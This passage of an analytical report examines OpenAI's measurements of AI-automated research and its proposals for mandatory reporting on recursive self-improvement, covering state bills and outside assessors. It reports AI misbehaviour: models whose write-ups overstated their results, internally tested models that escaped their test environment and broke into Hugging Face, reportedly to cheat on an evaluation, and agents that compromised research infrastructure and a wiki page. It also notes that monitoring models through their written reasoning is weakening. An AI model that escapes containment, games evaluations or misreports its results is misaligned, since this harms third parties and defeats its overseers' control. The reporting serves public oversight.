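The success rate covers only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI acknowledged that those choices had changed. If researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring and inference coding, agents with October's abilities would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers instead delegated four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in the agents. But researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work, which would lower the rate and hide some of the progress. OpenAI had reported in September that researchers were delegating more ambitious tasks over time, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

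Agent use had continued to climb. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, four times the August figure, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Running time averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, less than double the 3.1 reported in September. Part of the difference between these two increases may come from costlier models or from comparing a median with an average, but the apparent growth still depends heavily on the measure chosen. After the first report, Mink raised the possibility in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that such spending could widen the lead of companies with early access to their own models and large budgets for running them. An outside laboratory that paid list prices to match OpenAI's median researcher would spend about $600,000 per person over 250 working days.

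OpenAI also surveyed 101 people. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If the team lost those people for the same three months, this would imply that six people with agents are worth about ten without, a gain of roughly two thirds per person. That is a large effect, but the question was hypothetical and the respondents work for the company that makes the agents.

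The interviews were more critical. Researchers complained of "AI slop" and found fault with the agents' research judgment. OpenAI sampled some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and interviewees credited those to humans. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. If these accounts are right, agents began contributing ideas as well as labour within a single model generation.

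The output measures are harder to interpret. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, observed that lines of code changed per contributor had risen about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out. Grendel1209 doubted that lines of code tracked productivity and took the experiment count as evidence against a large speed-up. That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because experiments need computing power, which OpenAI had already identified as a limit on progress. Researchers might therefore run the same number of experiments but choose them better. A third output measure is the OpenAI ECI, whose full name Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives as the OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index. It could help settle the question because it tracks the capability of the models, which the code and experiments are meant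 to improve.

### Outside tests

Outside groups have mostly tested models on harder tasks than those OpenAI counts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

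Kirgis and colleagues had reached a similar result in July. Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team called its findings tentative and planned to enlarge the sample and test newer models. It also disclosed that its members were known for a particular position in the debate over recursive self-improvement, and that such tests leave researchers much freedom in design and interpretation. The team had recruited collaborators with different views to guard against bias.

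These results do not contradict OpenAI's. An agent can finish half of the afternoon-long jobs that researchers give it and still be unable to choose a good problem or recognise a failed idea, and OpenAI's own interviewees complained of poor judgment. The tests are evidence against reading "research intern" as a small version of a researcher who only needs more time. They are also quickly becoming outdated, since both appeared before GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated High. METR's November report on its own tests of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

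### What OpenAI chose to measure

OpenAI chose the measures in both reports, collected the data and decided what to publish. It used some outside tools, including Epoch AI's classification of research work, and published some unfavourable results, such as the 25% success rate on inference coding. Grendel1209, though sceptical of a large speed-up, welcomed the level of detail. But the reports are voluntary, so OpenAI could drop a measure as soon as the results became sensitive. It wrote in September that it would balance openness against protecting security and proprietary information.

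The most important omission is a direct estimate of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving because of AI. The framework's Critical threshold depends on the calendar time between generations of models, but none of the headline figures in either report is in those terms. OpenAI also did not say how many GPUs the intern ran on, although that was the only specification in Altman's original post.

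Anthropic's disclosures show that a company can get closer. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, although the estimate relied partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic also let METR assess its rate of progress. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR ran no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

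## OpenAI's 2026 proposals for mandatory reporting

OpenAI published its research figures voluntarily, but by then it was also arguing that the law should require companies to report such progress. It had taken a different position the previous autumn in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, nine days after Altman and Pachocki presented the intern and researcher goals. OpenAI wrote that its systems seemed closer to 80% than to 20% of the way to an AI researcher, but it wanted minimal new regulation for almost all uses of AI at that level, and no "50-state patchwork". It expected ordinary regulation to achieve little if far more powerful AI arrived quickly, and suggested working with the executive branch and with agencies in several countries on problems such as self-improving AI.

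OpenAI called for ongoing reports from companies and governments on AI's effects on the world, such as its effect on jobs. It did not propose that companies report how much of their own research AI was doing.

### The June 2026 blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a nine-page blueprint for federal legislation dated 2 June 2026, called RSI potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade. OpenAI wrote that policymakers could see little of companies' progress towards it, and proposed several legal duties to change that.

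OpenAI's proposals would make some of the information public. Developers would publish a safety framework and transparency reports describing how they evaluate severe risks, make deployment decisions and "responsibly track progress towards RSI". CAISI, the federal testing agency, would evaluate the most capable models before release. The developer would then have to publish the findings and its response to them.

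The more revealing information would go to the government. Developers would share "appropriate RSI-related measurements" with CAISI, and CAISI-certified outside assessors would periodically check them using CAISI's methods. The assessors would also examine powerful models that a company uses only internally. They would send their findings to CAISI, which would use them to inform policymakers. OpenAI did not propose publishing the findings. Companies would also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the rules, but OpenAI did not specify who would see the audits.

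On a literal reading, the public reports need to describe only how a company tracks its progress, not what it finds. A company could say that it surveys its researchers and counts its agents' working hours, but leave out the results. It could also redact material to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. These categories might cover most of what a laboratory knows about its own research methods. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) pointed out that the company would both write the report and decide what to withhold. The annual audit would not check the redactions. Khan proposed that companies file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator and that someone have the power to settle disputes over redactions.

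Suppose again that OpenAI gives its researchers a powerful agent in January and releases it in June. Under the blueprint, an assessor could tell CAISI about the agent in the spring. The public probably still wouldn't learn about it until June, because the mandatory test applies only before a public release.

CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If it missed its deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concluded that the "mandatory" test was closer to advisory and would constrain developers least when the agency was busiest, and suggested replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests.

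The case for OpenAI's version is that it keeps a government office from deciding which models people may use. Zvi Mowshowitz added in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the government would act if a result were alarming enough, whether or not the law allowed it to, and that the major companies would cooperate. But elsewhere in the post he doubts that the same federal government will enforce the rules. His assurance is also weak for a catastrophic risk, since neither publishing a warning nor suing the developer afterwards would undo the harm.

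### Reverse federalism

OpenAI called its legislative strategy "reverse federalism", in which states would legislate first and converge on similar rules. Congress would then adopt the common core as national law and preempt state laws that regulate "the same frontier safety risks". OpenAI took the core from SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and described those laws as a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint". States would keep authority over subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes a post by Nathan Calvin of Encode, who was unimpressed by the term: "Seems kinda like normal federalism to me."

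The blueprint departed from OpenAI's 2025 proposals. In August 2025, Lehane asked California to accept a company's signature on a European code or a federal agreement in place of the state's own rules. Under the blueprint, only a binding federal law with audits and penalties would override state law, and states could keep legislating until Congress acted. OpenAI had also moved away from the "purely voluntary" federal partnership Lehane proposed to the White House in March 2025.

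However, OpenAI still wanted one national set of rules on catastrophic risk, built around a federal agency. Under its proposals, California's attorney general would lose the power to enforce SB 53, and states could not pass stricter rules on the same risks, even if they later found the federal ones too weak.

Khan worried mainly that preemption would end working state laws before the federal system could replace them. Congress can preempt state laws with one sentence of legislation, but CAISI would need years to develop tests and certify assessors. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which might mean either that Congress has passed the law or that the system is running. A statute could prevent a gap by letting each state duty lapse only when its federal equivalent is in operation.

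Mowshowitz considered the blueprint a serious starting point and better than expected, but had reservations about the bargain. Fines of a million dollars, the maximum under SB 53, would not deter companies of this size. Federal officials might enforce the law selectively or not at all. The state laws were already compromises, and Congress might weaken them further. Mowshowitz would accept preemption of state provisions that duplicate federal ones, such as rules on audits and transparency reports, but thought all state authority over frontier risk was a lot to give up for modest transparency, especially if Congress never returned to the subject. This narrower preemption would address most of OpenAI's complaint about duplicated rules but would not create the single national framework the company wants.

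### After the Hugging Face break-in

The incident reports that OpenAI proposed in June covered only "deployed models". In July, two models OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, and the blueprint's incident rule would not have required it either. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

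Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a legal duty to disclose such attacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. In the request, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI called the act an "important foundation" but wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

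The request extended OpenAI's position to models that are already dangerous but not yet public. Calvin welcomed that part because the idea that an unreleased model could do harm was still new to policymakers. The Next Web attributes a less generous reading, which could also be true, to Pranav Dixit of *Business Insider*. In that reading, OpenAI could advertise how well its models hack and then take credit for slowing them down. The definition was also narrow and would not have covered the agents that compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure that summer, because no third party was involved.

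California's legislative session was in its final days, and the amendment does not appear to have passed. In September Lehane was still calling for a related requirement that a company promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems its models had broken into during development. The notice would go only to that organisation.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that evidence had emerged in early September that another group of OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that OpenAI had failed to disclose the incident. Whether Lehane's rule would cover such a case might depend on whether the agents had to bypass security controls to edit the page.

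### The statements of 6 September

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) went much further than the blueprint, which proposed a test that could not delay a release. Pachocki wanted voluntary commitments such as the Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into RSI, and he did not think any laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

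Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards RSI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and that the best argument for quickly training smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. Kahn called this circular because the proposed remedy for dangerous AI is more powerful AI. Common limits are one way to avoid this problem, since a company that races only to keep up has less reason to race if its rivals face the same limits.

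OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and Pachocki reported in the essay that the company could rely on this less and less. This is also a difficulty for OpenAI's August request, because the available methods limit what a legal duty to monitor models can achieve.

OpenAI published its first progress report the same day, writing that it and its competitors should be "required to publicly track our progress toward RSI". It attributed this view to the blueprint, but the new wording was stronger. The blueprint had proposed giving the measurements to CAISI and having companies tell the public only how they track progress. OpenAI did not say which figures the law should require, how often companies should publish them, or who would check them.

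### Four California bills

Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned and encouraged states to "fill the vacuum" until then. He endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

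Newsom signed all four within three weeks. CIO Dive reported the signing of the first two on the day Lehane's essay appeared. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) covers the third, and *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the fourth.

| Bill | What it does | Who has new duties | Signed |
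|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | Assessors | 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency | Auditors | 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires safeguards, risk assessments and audits for companion chatbots that minors use | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI | 10 September |
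| AB 1864 | Requires screening of customers and orders for synthetic genes | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers | 30 September |

OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the bills. The endorsements came too late to affect the votes in the legislature, and only SB 1119 places its main duties on companies like OpenAI. The company had already backed that bill in its 28 August letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026). None of the four bills requires a company to report how far it has automated its research.

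OpenAI's position on SB 813 is still a meaningful concession. In 2025 Lehane had argued that federal and European bodies could carry out reviews that a state could not. He later wrote that OpenAI preferred federal rules for assessors but that California could help establish them if the federal government did not act. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) saw the company's part in negotiating SB 1119 as evidence of a wider change in its approach to state regulation.

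Lehane was less candid about OpenAI's past position on SB 53, which he listed among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI lobbied against the bill in 2025, and The Next Web reported that the company did not support it until after Newsom had signed it. Lehane's claim is therefore accurate only for the period since the signing. Calvin called OpenAI's statement about supporting the bill "a little funny".

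The best known of several proposals before Congress was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It included preemption and incident reporting, and Khan estimated that it implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. Lehane had told the *Guardian* in August that he expected a national law early in 2027, after a new Congress arrived. Congress does not appear to have passed one by early December 2026, so the state laws remain in force.

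### Missing measurements, costs and liability

The groundwork for a federal law on OpenAI's model is not yet in place. Khan noted that there was no agreed way to measure RSI or loss of control, that OpenAI had not defined "severe risk", and that few organisations were qualified to audit a frontier developer. Writing the definitions alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

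OpenAI conceded much of this. It wrote that policymakers lacked reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, asked CAISI to treat the problem as urgent, and proposed adding the agency's duties in stages. But CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures, using data they supply. Khan warned that whoever defines the benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous. Khan added that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them itself, which might be quicker and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

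Khan considered the transparency rules the part of the blueprint that Congress could enact soonest. OpenAI has since published its agents' running time and success rates in its progress reports, which shows that a company can already report these figures. Congress could require them now, with common definitions, and add better measures later.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, raised another objection. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's August proposals could create a "moat" around established companies by forcing smaller ones to pay for more staff and monitoring, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Lehane's answer is that the rules should apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems.

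That answers the objection for a start-up that builds products on someone else's model. It is less convincing for a company trying to become OpenAI's next rival. Most of SB 53's duties depend on a company's revenue, but Lehane wants national rules based on capability, which could apply to a young laboratory with a powerful model and few customers. This makes sense for safety, since a small developer's model can be just as dangerous. Khan compared the tests and audits to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier. How much they would protect OpenAI from new rivals depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the assessments, and the blueprint leaves both open.

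OpenAI's position on liability is also unsettled. In the blueprint it opposed "blanket safe harbors", but fifteen months earlier it had asked the White House for liability protections. It also reportedly supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability. Opposing blanket safe harbors is compatible with supporting the bill if "blanket" means unconditional. OpenAI could then still support a law that shielded companies that met certain conditions, even though such a law could leave victims without compensation. Khan observed that OpenAI had not said whether complying with the federal rules would protect a company from lawsuits or only count as evidence that it had taken care.

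### Outside scrutiny in practice

In mid-November 2026, without waiting for a law to require it, OpenAI announced agreements to admit assessors from four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

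This arrangement is more open than the blueprint in one respect, since the blueprint would send assessors' findings to CAISI without requiring anyone to publish them. It is weaker in others, because OpenAI chose the assessors, CAISI did not certify them, and there is no outside referee for redactions of the kind Khan recommended. The four assessors also do not judge how close OpenAI is to RSI, which is what OpenAI most wants governments to be informed about.

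Assessors inside a company also depend on what its employees feel free to tell them. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced the agreements, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

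It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A company that works with an outside evaluator can still have good reason to control what information the evaluator receives, and OpenAI may hold evidence it cannot publish. But the dispute was about contact with one of the organisations that OpenAI soon afterwards presented as an independent check. The blueprint's whistleblower rule might not have helped the researchers. It would protect employees who report credible concerns to company leadership, regulators or "other appropriate authorities", but OpenAI did not say whether these authorities would include outside evaluators such as METR.
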